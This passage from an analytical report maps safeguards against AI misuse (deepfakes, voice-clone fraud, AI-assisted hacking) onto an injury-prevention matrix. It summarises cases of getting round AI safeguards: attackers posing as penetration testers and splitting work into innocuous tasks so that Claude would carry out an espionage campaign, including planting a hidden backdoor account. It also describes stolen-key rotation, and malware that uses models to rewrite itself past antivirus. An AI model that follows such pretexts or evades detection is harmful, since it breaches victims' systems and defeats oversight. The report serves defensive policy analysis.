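The government cannot recall an open-weight model by emergency order, so it would have to block a dangerous one before release. A US law would also have little power over a developer in another country.

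## Protection while the harm is under way

Some harmful output will get past all the earlier defenses and reach a victim. Seat belts and air bags have a fraction of a second to act in a car crash. Defenses against misuse usually have longer, from the few minutes of a fraudulent phone call to the weeks an intruder may spend in a company's network. Many still fail because nobody notices the harm in time.

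| Column | Defenses during the event | What the victim has to do at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Recognizing a fake, calling back on a known number | Act correctly every time |
| Agent, with its vehicle and vector | Closing the misuser's account | Nothing |
| Technical environment | Labels on synthetic media, image matching, payment holds, divided networks | Notice the label; otherwise little or nothing |
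| Social environment | Takedown deadlines, police orders to banks | Usually report the harm |

### Closing a misuser's account

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse while it is happening. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators do this. They learn of suspicious activity from detection tools, colleagues, outside partners and public sources, then review what the user was doing, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. Unlike the classifiers that check requests and answers, investigators can consider weeks of activity together.

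A ban separates the misuser from the model. It counts as an event measure only if the attack has already reached a victim.

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

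The group had persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. It also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The activity went on for so long that it eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The company did not say when the campaign began, so it is unknown how long the group had access to Claude.

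Ten days is a long time compared with the pace of the attacks, since in another example Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents by intelligence value. Banning the first account at once could alert the group before investigators have found its other accounts, which is a reason to wait. But intrusions can continue through those accounts in the meantime.

The bans may not have ended the event for every victim either. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account that the group could use to get back into the victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed such access to other teams. A ban from Claude leaves the hidden account in place until the victim removes it, so warning the victim early may do more good than the ban.

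Claude's errors slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check everything it claimed to have found. Nobody intended these errors as a safeguard, and they will probably slow attackers less as models become more reliable.

### Stolen keys and returning users

Misusers have since found ways to make bans less effective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude at the customer's expense. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A lone hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties,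 media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

Disabling a stolen API key also cuts off the honest customer who owns it, which gives the provider a reason to confirm the theft first. The owner may notice the theft before the provider does, because the misuser's requests appear on the owner's bill. A spending cap on each key would limit the damage even if nobody checked the bill.

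Intrusions have become very fast. In one breach, a ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another affiliate, using AI for nearly all of the work, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. An investigation that takes days will usually come too late to help the current victim, though it can still protect later ones.

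Users banned by Anthropic can also return. In May 2026 the company closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator regained access within days, and the platform sent more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the virologists intended harm, but fraudsters and hackers could use the same methods.

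Providers also miss things that outsiders notice. A tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that was producing daily material for a local radio station. In several other influence campaigns, Anthropic banned the accounts before the content had found a real audience. A provider can act this early because it can see a campaign while someone is still writing it, but it can no longer see what happens to the material once it is on the air or on social media.

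Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This gives a provider more chances to interrupt an attack after it has reached the victim. However, the analysis covers only accounts about which Anthropic had enough detail, and a count of banned accounts cannot measure how much misuse the company missed.

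In November 2025, Google reported an experimental malicious program called PromptFlux, which asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. If malicious code depends on a model while it runs, the model's provider can act on the code itself by disabling the code's API key, which works much like the automatic shutoff on Haddon's factory machine.

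Open-weight models have no such shutoff. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says attacks have become cheaper largely because hacking software is widely available and attackers can combine it with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. It adds that none of the weaknesses being exploited are new, so ordinary security measures still help.

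### Recognizing a fake and calling back

Someone who receives a cloned voice or a fabricated video may notice that it is fake, but people are bad at this. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers by Diel and colleagues found that participants correctly told real from synthetic media about 56 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, which was within the margin of error. Average accuracy was about 62 percent for audio, 57 percent for video and 53 percent for images, but these figures are too uncertain to show that voices are easier to judge. Training and other aids raised the overall average to about 65 percent.

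Real victims may do worse than this. Participants in such experiments usually know that some of the material is fake, while an employee who gets an urgent call from the supposed finance director gets no warning. Generators have also improved since the experiments. But a real call comes with clues that a laboratory recording lacks, such as a strange request or an unfamiliar bank account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted scams are, so it is hard to know how many people recognize them.

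Calling back on a known number means the employee does not have to judge the voice. The employee hangs up and calls the director's number from the company directory, because any number the caller supplied may be false. A fraudster can imitate the director's voice and make a false number appear on the employee's screen, but usually cannot answer the director's phone. Confirming by text message is less safe. In one of Anthropic's cases, Russian hackers took over victims' WhatsApp accounts, and in another, a misuser cloned an activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts in Iran.

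No trial seems to have measured how much callbacks reduce fraud. The method is sound if people follow it, but the phishing trials give reason to doubt that they always will. A company can make part of this active measure passive, and less dependent on memory, by setting its payment software to release large transfers only after a second employee confirms them.

None of this helps a victim who does not know anything is happening. The hackers who took over the WhatsApp accounts turned off read receipts so that the owners would not notice the hackers copying conversations in bulk. They also designed some of their malicious code to freeze security updates on infected computers.

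### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in an image, recording or text so that suitable software can detect it but people cannot. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about where the file came from and how it was edited. Several large technology companies support a common standard for these records, called Content Credentials.

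Watermarks and provenance records can both support investigations by linking content to the system that produced it. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that simple editing or compression can remove or distort a watermark. Provenance records are often even easier to lose, since a screenshot does not preserve them. A missing mark therefore proves little, especially since someone misusing AI can run an open-weight generator that never adds one.

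A mark helps during the event only if someone reads it and tells the viewer in time. On social media, the platform usually has to do this. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a working provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that the video was not real. The test used only one video, and platforms may have improved since.

How much a label helps depends on the harm. Voters who see that a video of a politician is synthetic may stop believing it. A label does much less for a pupil in a fabricated sexual image, because classmates may already know the image is fake and share it anyway. An ordinary phone call has no place to display a label.

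### Matching known images

Platforms can stop further copies of an image once someone has identified the first. Software reduces the image to a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, and adds it to a list. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes its fingerprint and blocks the upload if the fingerprint matches one on the list. These fingerprints are designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes an image or changes its colors slightly, but heavier editing can prevent a match.

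StopNCII, a free service for adults, creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on the victim's own device. It shares only the fingerprint with participating platforms, so the victim does not have to send the image to a stranger. The victim has to act only once, and the platforms then block matching uploads. But the victim needs a copy of the image, and platforms that do not take part will not block it.

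Generative models weaken this defense because someone blocked from reposting a fabricated image can generate another of the same person with a different fingerprint. Matching would also have done little against the first appearance of the Grok images, since they were new and not on any list. It could only have slowed their spread afterwards.

### Holding suspicious payments

A bank can delay a payment that looks unusual, such as one to a new recipient or one much larger than normal. The hold works even if a cloned voice has fully convinced the customer. Since October 2024, British rules have allowed banks to delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

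The delay helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the hold ends. The bank may call the customer, or the employee may mention the payment to the real director. Fraudsters often coach their victims to tell the bank that everything is in order. Holds also inconvenience honest customers, so a bank deciding when to hold a payment faces much the same choice as a developer setting a classifier's threshold.

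Cryptocurrency exchanges have a stronger reason to use holds, because confirmed transfers are normally irreversible. The Binance hackers took the first coins within minutes. A one-hour hold on exceptionally large transfers might have let staff stop much of the theft, if the hackers could not disable the hold too.

### Dividing and defending a network

Companies can limit an intrusion by dividing their network into segments, so that someone who takes over one computer cannot easily reach the rest. The segments work like fire doors, which contain a fire wherever it starts. Active defense adds people and software that look for intruders, disconnect infected machines and cancel stolen credentials.

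Active defense relies partly on recognizing known malicious code, and AI is making that less dependable. The Russian hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report had an automated system that monitored whether security products detected their programs. When one did, AI rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it. Dividing a network avoids this problem because it does not depend on identifying the code.

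The UK AI Security Institute has tested how far a well-protected network can resist the strongest models when no humans are defending it. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, has stronger controls than the institute's earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions.

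| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The title refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

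A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no login credentials. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute says the models effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about the matrix's event phase than about keeping intruders out. It suggests that good automatic controls are not enough to contain these models once they are inside.

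But the network had no security team to watch for the intruder and respond, so the test did not measure whether, or how soon, defenders would have noticed the models. It also did not measure whether a model could have kept its access after someone disconnected machines and reset passwords, or how much damage it could have done first. The network also had no cloud systems or real users. The AI Security Institute had already said that its earlier test networks lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. Without such a penalty, a model can succeed with methods that would quickly get it detected in a real company.

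The absence of defenders from these runs could matter a great deal. A team that noticed the intrusion after three hours would have had about twelve hours left to respond in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, but little more than two in its fastest. A company whose staff check alerts only during office hours could easily lose that time overnight.

There is some evidence that models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. That is encouraging for companies with active defenders, but a score of about half is already high, and isolated tasks are a poor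 guide to how a model would do in a long contest with a human team.

Defenders can use AI too, though perhaps not as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that attacks are likely to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep pace. One difficulty is that a defensive system can do harm by mistake. If it wrongly disconnects a hospital's servers, patients may suffer, whereas an attacker who makes a mistake can usually try again. Companies therefore have good reason to keep a person in charge of drastic actions, even though that slows their response.

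### Emergency procedures

When an intrusion takes three hours, the people on duty need permission to act without waiting to reach a senior manager. A company can decide in advance who may disconnect a server or freeze payments at night, and promise not to punish that person for a false alarm. This costs little compared with most technical defenses.

Public authorities usually work more slowly. Ofcom's investigation of X, opened within days of the surge in Grok images, was still unfinished nine months later. An investigation may change how a platform behaves in future, but victims cannot rely on it to remove an image that is already spreading.

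Fixed deadlines for removal come closer to an emergency procedure. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms must remove a nonconsensual intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This duty took effect in May 2026. The 48 hours begin only after the victim has found and reported the image, and a whole school could see it in that time. But if the image would otherwise stay online for months, the deadline could prevent most of the exposure.

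Singapore has gone further against fraud. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's transactions, initially for up to 30 days, if the police reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer. The power is meant for victims who still trust the fraudster after police, relatives or the bank have tried to persuade them otherwise. It protects these victims, but it also temporarily takes away control of their own money.

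## Treatment, remedy and learning after the harm

The post-event phase begins when the message, image or malicious code has stopped acting on the victim. After a car crash, people have to report where the injured are, send an ambulance, give first aid and get each patient to a suitable hospital. Baker and Haddon wanted one emergency system to combine these steps. They cited a study in which patients in a major US city often did not get even the most basic trauma care.

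Victims of AI misuse have no single service to call for help. A defrauded customer calls the bank, a person shown in a fabricated image writes to a platform, and a hacked company hires specialists. The help victims get depends heavily on the kind of harm and the country they live in.

### Image removal services

Taking down an image ends an event, so removal is on the boundary between two rows of the matrix. The organizations that arrange removal also do much of the work that follows. In Britain, adults can turn to the Revenge Porn Helpline, which explains the law, helps victims collect evidence and asks platforms to remove images. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* records 24,786 reports that year. Of these, 4,390 were direct contacts, mostly by phone or email, and the rest were sessions with a chatbot on the helpline's website. The charity that runs the helpline built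 the chatbot after finding that 60 percent of enquiries came in the evening or at weekends.

The helpline asked platforms to remove 20,841 images for people who contacted it in 2025 and another 4,165 for earlier clients. Over 94 percent of them have been removed. Women appeared in 98.9 percent of the images from 2025. Ireland's hotline had a similar removal rate of 96 percent, and removal took between three minutes and 24 hours, according to the Irish Examiner's *Reports of computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose 325% last year* (2026).

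These rates cover only images that someone found and reported. Few of the helpline's cases involve AI. It received 63 reports of synthetic sexual images in 2025 and 58 in 2024. Mortimer does not conclude from this that such images are rare. People often make them to impress their peers, so the victims may never learn that the images exist, and a service that relies on victims to come forward can't help them.

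Children in Britain have a separate service, Report Remove. It received 1,894 reports in 2025, according to *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) by the IWF, a charity that works to remove child abuse images. In the first half of 2026, children sent the service 420 reports of suspected fakes, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

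Some platforms, mostly based abroad, ignore removal requests. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, passed in 2026, provides for a register of confirmed intimate images and requires companies to share the images' digital fingerprints. The register could spare victims from reporting the same image to one site after another.

### Counseling and false helpers

The helpline referred clients to mental health services in 23 percent of cases and to legal advice in 14 percent. Clients reported 225 times that an existing mental health condition had become worse, and 50 times that they had thought about suicide. Trauma surgeons can count how many of their patients survive, but Mortimer gives no figures on how many of these clients got counseling, how long they waited or whether it helped.

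Of the 320 clients who said they had gone to the police, 244 described a bad experience, such as inaction or being blamed for what had happened. People the police had helped may have had less reason to call a helpline, so bad experiences may be less common among all victims who go to the police.

Victims in distress are also easy to exploit. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, persuaded a federal court to temporarily halt the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which sells help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The FTC alleges that the company charged thousands of dollars and falsely promised to identify the criminals and end the attacks (*FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme*, 2026). The case is still open. Advertisements for paid services can also push a platform's own removal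 form down in search results, so victims looking for the form may find those services first, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*.

### Refunds for fraud victims

Britain has the best-documented remedy for fraud. It covers "authorized push payment" scams, in which a fraudster tricks people into sending the money themselves, for example by using a cloned voice. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, though they may deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Victims do not have to show how the fraudster produced the message, so the remedy applies whether the fraudster used an open-weight model, a closed model or no AI at all.

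Over the first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88 percent of eligible losses, according to the PSR (2026), Britain's payments regulator. They closed 82 percent of claims within five business days and 98 percent within 35. They rejected about 3 percent because the customer had not taken enough care.

The refunded share of losses is lower when it includes claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that victims got back 65 percent of all their losses from these scams, up from 54 percent before the scheme. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are generally ineligible, as are most payments between two accounts in the victim's own name. The refunded share ranged across firms from 21 to 94 percent, though some of this gap comes from differences in record-keeping.

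Victims also have to claim their refund. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the scheme, and only half of scam victims sought a refund. Victims must report the scam within 13 months, but victims of investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to do so. That average comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, which represents fraud victims, and may not be typical. The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so a company large enough to have a finance director would usually have to absorb the loss from a voice-clone fraud.

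The refunds seem to have helped prevent fraud too. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. Before the scheme, a firm whose customer received stolen money had little financial reason to look for it. After it began, the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 percent. The scheme applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, and unusually high rates often fall on their own. But firms said in interviews that the refund rule had led them to add or speed up measures such as payment holds and better monitoring.

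Some fraudsters may have moved to payments that the scheme does not cover. Between 2023 and 2025, losses on international transfers rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Together these increases exceed the £73 million fall, but the figures are not directly comparable because many of the cryptocurrency scams are already counted in the total that fell. Cryptocurrency fraud was also growing before the scheme began.

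Frontier Economics estimates that the scheme costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which is less than the fall in fraud. It found no evidence that customers had become less careful because they expected a refund. The regulator planned to consult formally on the uneven results in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

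### Restoring an attacked network

A hacked company has to remove the intruder's access before it can safely resume normal work. It looks for accounts and programs the intruder left behind, replaces passwords and keys, and rebuilds infected machines from clean copies. It then restores its data from backups, ideally ones the intruder could not reach. If the company misses an account, like the one Claude hid in a victim's network during the 2025 espionage campaign, the intruder can get back in.

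Recovery also can't erase what the intruder has learned, such as which Binance engineers worked on the wallets. There seem to be no public figures on how quickly victims of AI-assisted attacks recover, or whether they take longer than other hacking victims.

### What a developer can do afterwards

A company that hosts its own model can correct or withdraw it after an incident, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This may prevent another incident, but it does not help people already harmed through the model's misuse.

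Providers can help investigators identify who misused a model if they log which account made each request and what the model produced. Investigators can then bring the provider a fabricated image or a piece of malicious code and ask who made it. The technology news site Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them to the US center that collects reports of such material.

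Deciding how long to keep logs is difficult because they also contain honest users' private requests. Anthropic's default for Mythos is 30 days. That may be enough for an intrusion noticed within a week, but it is too short for an investment scam that the victim discovers after a year. Logs can also point to the wrong person, since a request made with a stolen API key appears under the key owner's name.

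A provider can warn victims only if it can identify them. Hackers often have to give a model the names or addresses of their targets, and Anthropic was able to notify organizations affected by the espionage campaign. A request to undress someone in a photo may not include the person's name, and a voice model's logs do not identify who will be called with the cloned voice.

None of this is possible with copies of an open-weight model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models the researchers examined closely, 96 percent targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers.

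A sharing site can delete a model's page to prevent further downloads, and it could warn the person the model imitates. But neither the site nor the developer can erase copies people have already downloaded or find out what they have made with them. The developer can publish a safer version, much as a carmaker recalls a car with faulty brakes, but a misuser, unlike a driver, would rather keep the unsafe one.

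### The Take It Down Act in force

Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The victim or an authorized representative can sign it.

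Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* warns that victims may struggle to keep up with newly generated images because each one requires another request. Orrick says it is still unclear how hard platforms must look for copies.

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the duty and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It later sent warning letters to 12 websites that offer nudify tools, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. In the letters, the FTC threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation but did not formally find that anyone had broken the law. As of early December, the agency does not seem to have sued a platform under the act. Techdirt has urged platforms to publish figures on their removals. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how often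 platforms remove content on time.

There is some reason to think a legal duty will help. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), researchers reported AI-generated nude images to X under either copyright law or X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed the images far more quickly when the reports relied on copyright law.

Sites that exist to share such images may be harder to influence. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. Midway through, the House of Representatives passed the act, and a week later a major deepfake site, MrDeepfakes, shut down. The researchers used activity in other categories of pornography on the same sites to estimate what would have happened without these events. Posts of sexual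 deepfakes and requests for them rose above the estimate, and the researchers saw no sign that the sites were removing any.

However, the study ended almost eight months before the removal duty began. It measured how people reacted to a new law and a site closure together, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. On one of the sites, activity had started to rise before either event. The study provides good evidence that passing a law did not by itself deter these users, but little evidence about what enforcement might achieve.

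### Prosecution and lawsuits

Prosecutors can act against a whole site. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized websites that had published fabricated nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure takes down many images without requiring each woman to find and report the images of her. Other sites may still have copies, and the rise in activity after MrDeepfakes closed suggests users can move to other sites.

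Civil courts can order someone to compensate a victim, but it is not yet clear who will have to pay for harm from AI misuse. Techdirt reports that several people have sued xAI over images Grok made of them, and that xAI has sued one of Grok's users. The person who made an image is the obvious defendant but may be anonymous or unable to pay. A developer usually has more money and can also change the model. If courts hold developers liable, they would put the cost on companies able to prevent similar harm, as the refund rule did with British payment firms. Liability would also give developers a reason to refuse more requests that are harmless. Whoever is liable, a judgment may take years, which is too long for a victim who needs counseling now.

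### Duties to report incidents

Injury researchers use records of past injuries to decide what to change. The law requires few such records for AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

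California's law is narrower, applying to a handful of leading developers and covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It would not require developers to report a fabricated image of a pupil or an ordinary voice-clone fraud, although these are among the most common kinds of misuse. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically on AI incidents.

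### Why incident counts are not rates

In 1974, Baker and Haddon described a much fuller system for tracking injuries. Each evening, staff at 119 American emergency rooms entered the day's product-related injuries into a simple electronic device, and a central agency in Washington collected the data overnight by telephone. The hospitals were a representative sample, so the agency could estimate how many people nationwide went to an emergency room with injuries from a particular product, such as a lawnmower. Officials used the results to set safety standards.

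| | Hospital surveillance in 1974 | Public AI incident databases | Reports required in the EU and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A representative sample of emergency rooms | Volunteers and experts, mostly using news stories | AI developers and, for some EU systems, the companies using them |
| What they report | All product-related injuries treated that day | Incidents that somebody noticed and submitted | Only incidents above a legal threshold |
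| Who can use the results | The public and the officials who set standards | Anyone | The authorities, with no duty to publish |

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database hold thousands of cases, which are useful for finding out how people misuse models. They can't show how often it happens. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as a product:

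recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as calls made with cloned voices. Suppose a database lists 100 voice-clone frauds one year and 200 the next. Fraudsters may have made twice as many calls, each call may have become twice as likely to succeed, or journalists may have covered twice as large a share of the cases. Better safeguards would help with the first two, but the third would mean the danger had not increased.

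If the recorded share stays the same, it cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. But media interest in AI has changed a great deal since 2022, so the recorded share may have changed too. The rise in children's reports of suspected fakes is similarly ambiguous, since more children may have been targeted or more may have heard of the service.

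A single entry can also distort the total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of conversations behind those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve entries described individual people, so nearly all of the increase seems to come from a few entries that summarized many conversations. One of those was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

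More careful sorting does not solve this problem, because it cannot reveal incidents that nobody reported. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the same database across 13 categories of harm. The model's ratings match those of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. But MIT warns that the voluntary reports are a biased sample.

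To calculate rates of misuse, researchers would need figures that providers rarely publish, such as how many images of real people their models edit or how many voices their customers clone. Nobody has those figures for open-weight models. Researchers could instead measure exposure among potential victims. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to voice-clone fraud by combining census data with surveys of how many people of each age have encountered scams. They recommend giving no figure when experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

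British payment firms record every transfer as well as every reported scam, so Frontier Economics could measure losses relative to exposure, which here is the total amount sent. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent, so the fall did not come from people sending less money. The published figures do not separate scams that used AI. Banks could add a question about cloned voices to the claim form, though many victims would not know the answer.

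## Which cells current safeguards leave empty

Current safeguards put at least one measure in each of the matrix's twelve cells.

| Phase | Host | Agent, with its vehicle and vector | Technical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Keeping photos, recordings and staff details private; installing patches | Data filtering, refusal training, classifiers, staged release, vetted access | Security keys, software fixes, DNA order screening, app store removals | Criminal offenses, bans on nudify tools, rules on releasing models |
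| Event | Recognizing fakes, family code words, fraud training | Closing accounts, disabling stolen keys | Image matching, labels, payment holds, network controls | Takedown deadlines, removal services, call-back rules, police orders to banks |
| Post-event | Counseling, knowing how to claim a refund, rebuilding machines | Correcting or withdrawing a model, tracing misusers through logs | Offline backups, recovering transfers, registers of known images | Refund rules, prosecution, lawsuits, incident reports |

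Some measures could go in more than one column. A software maker that fixes a flaw changes the technical environment, but installing the fix is a host measure because it makes the company harder to attack. Calling back is something the employee does, but it is listed under the social environment because most employees do it to follow a company rule. The entry on staff details comes from Bernardi and colleagues, who suggest making it harder for criminals to find employees' names and contact details.

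### Four meanings of "empty"

A grid with no blanks can still offer poor protection, because a measure that hardly anyone uses fills a cell as easily as a proven one. A cell can be empty in four senses:

- **None:** nobody seems to have a measure that works there.
- **Little used:** a measure exists, but few people or countries use it.
- **Untested:** people use a measure, but nobody has shown whether it reduces the harm.
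- **Weak:** researchers have tested a measure and found that it does little.

A planner would respond differently to each kind of gap. A cell with no measure needs a new one, if one is possible at all. A little-used measure may only need money or publicity, while an untested one needs a study. If a measure is weak, the money may do more good in another cell.

The next table applies these labels to three harms and adds "helps" for measures with some evidence of a benefit. If a cell has several measures, the entry covers the one that seems to matter most for that harm.

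| Cell | Sexual deepfakes | Payment fraud | AI-assisted intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event, host | Keeping photos private: little used | Keeping recordings private: little used | Installing patches: untested |
| Pre-event, agent | Refusals and filters: helps | Checks by voice-model providers: untested | Classifiers and vetted access: helps |
| Pre-event, technical | App store removals: untested | Checks on advertisers: untested | Security keys and software fixes: untested |
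| Pre-event, social | Offenses and tool bans: untested | Fraud law: untested | Rules on releasing models: little used |
| Event, host | None | Recognizing a cloned voice: weak | Phishing training: weak |
| Event, agent | None | None | Account bans: untested |
| Event, technical | Image matching: untested | Payment holds: untested | Automatic network controls: weak |
| Event, social | Removal services: helps | Call-back rules: untested | Authority to disconnect machines: untested |
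| Post-event, host | Counseling: untested | Knowing how to claim a refund: little used | Rebuilding machines: untested |
| Post-event, agent | Tracing through logs: untested | Tracing through logs: untested | Correcting the model: untested |
| Post-event, technical | Registers of known images: little used | Recovering transfers: untested | Offline backups: untested |
| Post-event, social | Prosecution: untested | Refund rules: helps | AI incident reports: little used |

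These labels are judgments, and another planner might change several of them. A measure labeled "untested" lacks evidence but may still work. For example, installing a patch closes the flaw it was written for, but there seem to be no figures on how many AI-assisted intrusions patching prevents.

Of the 36 entries, four have evidence of a benefit, 20 are untested, six are little used, three are weak and three are "none". The usual problem is therefore that ideas for safeguards exist but lack evidence.

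### Different harms, different gaps

For sexual deepfakes, the worst gaps come while the image is circulating. The person shown can do nothing to become less vulnerable to it, and closing the maker's account with the image generator leaves the image online. The two measures that help come before and after this stage. Grok produced far fewer revealing images once its developer restricted it, and a British helpline gets most of the images reported to it removed. But refusals don't prevent the misuse of open-weight generators, and a removal service can't act on an image nobody has found.

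The US removal duty also leaves a lot of work to victims. A platform has 48 hours to act on a victim's request, and if it does nothing, the victim has to complain to the regulator, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Prosecution has at least begun, and Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced the arrest of two people for violating the act.

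Payment fraud has nearly the opposite pattern, since the best evidence is for safeguards at the end of the process. Safeguards on voice models are largely untested, and a provider seems to have no way to stop a call already under way. But a bank can hold back or refund the money, whereas nobody can undo the days when a pupil's whole school was looking at a fake image of them. Prevention outside the model is less developed. The FTC asked for comments only in September 2026 on whether its rule against impersonation should address advertising practices that may spread such scams, according to Newsroom America (2026).

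Of the three harms, only AI-assisted intrusion has a measure in every cell, but two of those measures did poorly in tests. Phishing training made little difference, and the strongest models got through a simulated company's automatic controls, though no humans were defending it. Most of the rules on releasing models are still bills, and the US government's pre-release reviews are voluntary.

A single matrix for all AI misuse would hide these differences. It would list payment holds and counseling together, although a payment hold is no use to the pupil and counseling does not remove an intruder from a network.

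### Is most of the effort in one cell?

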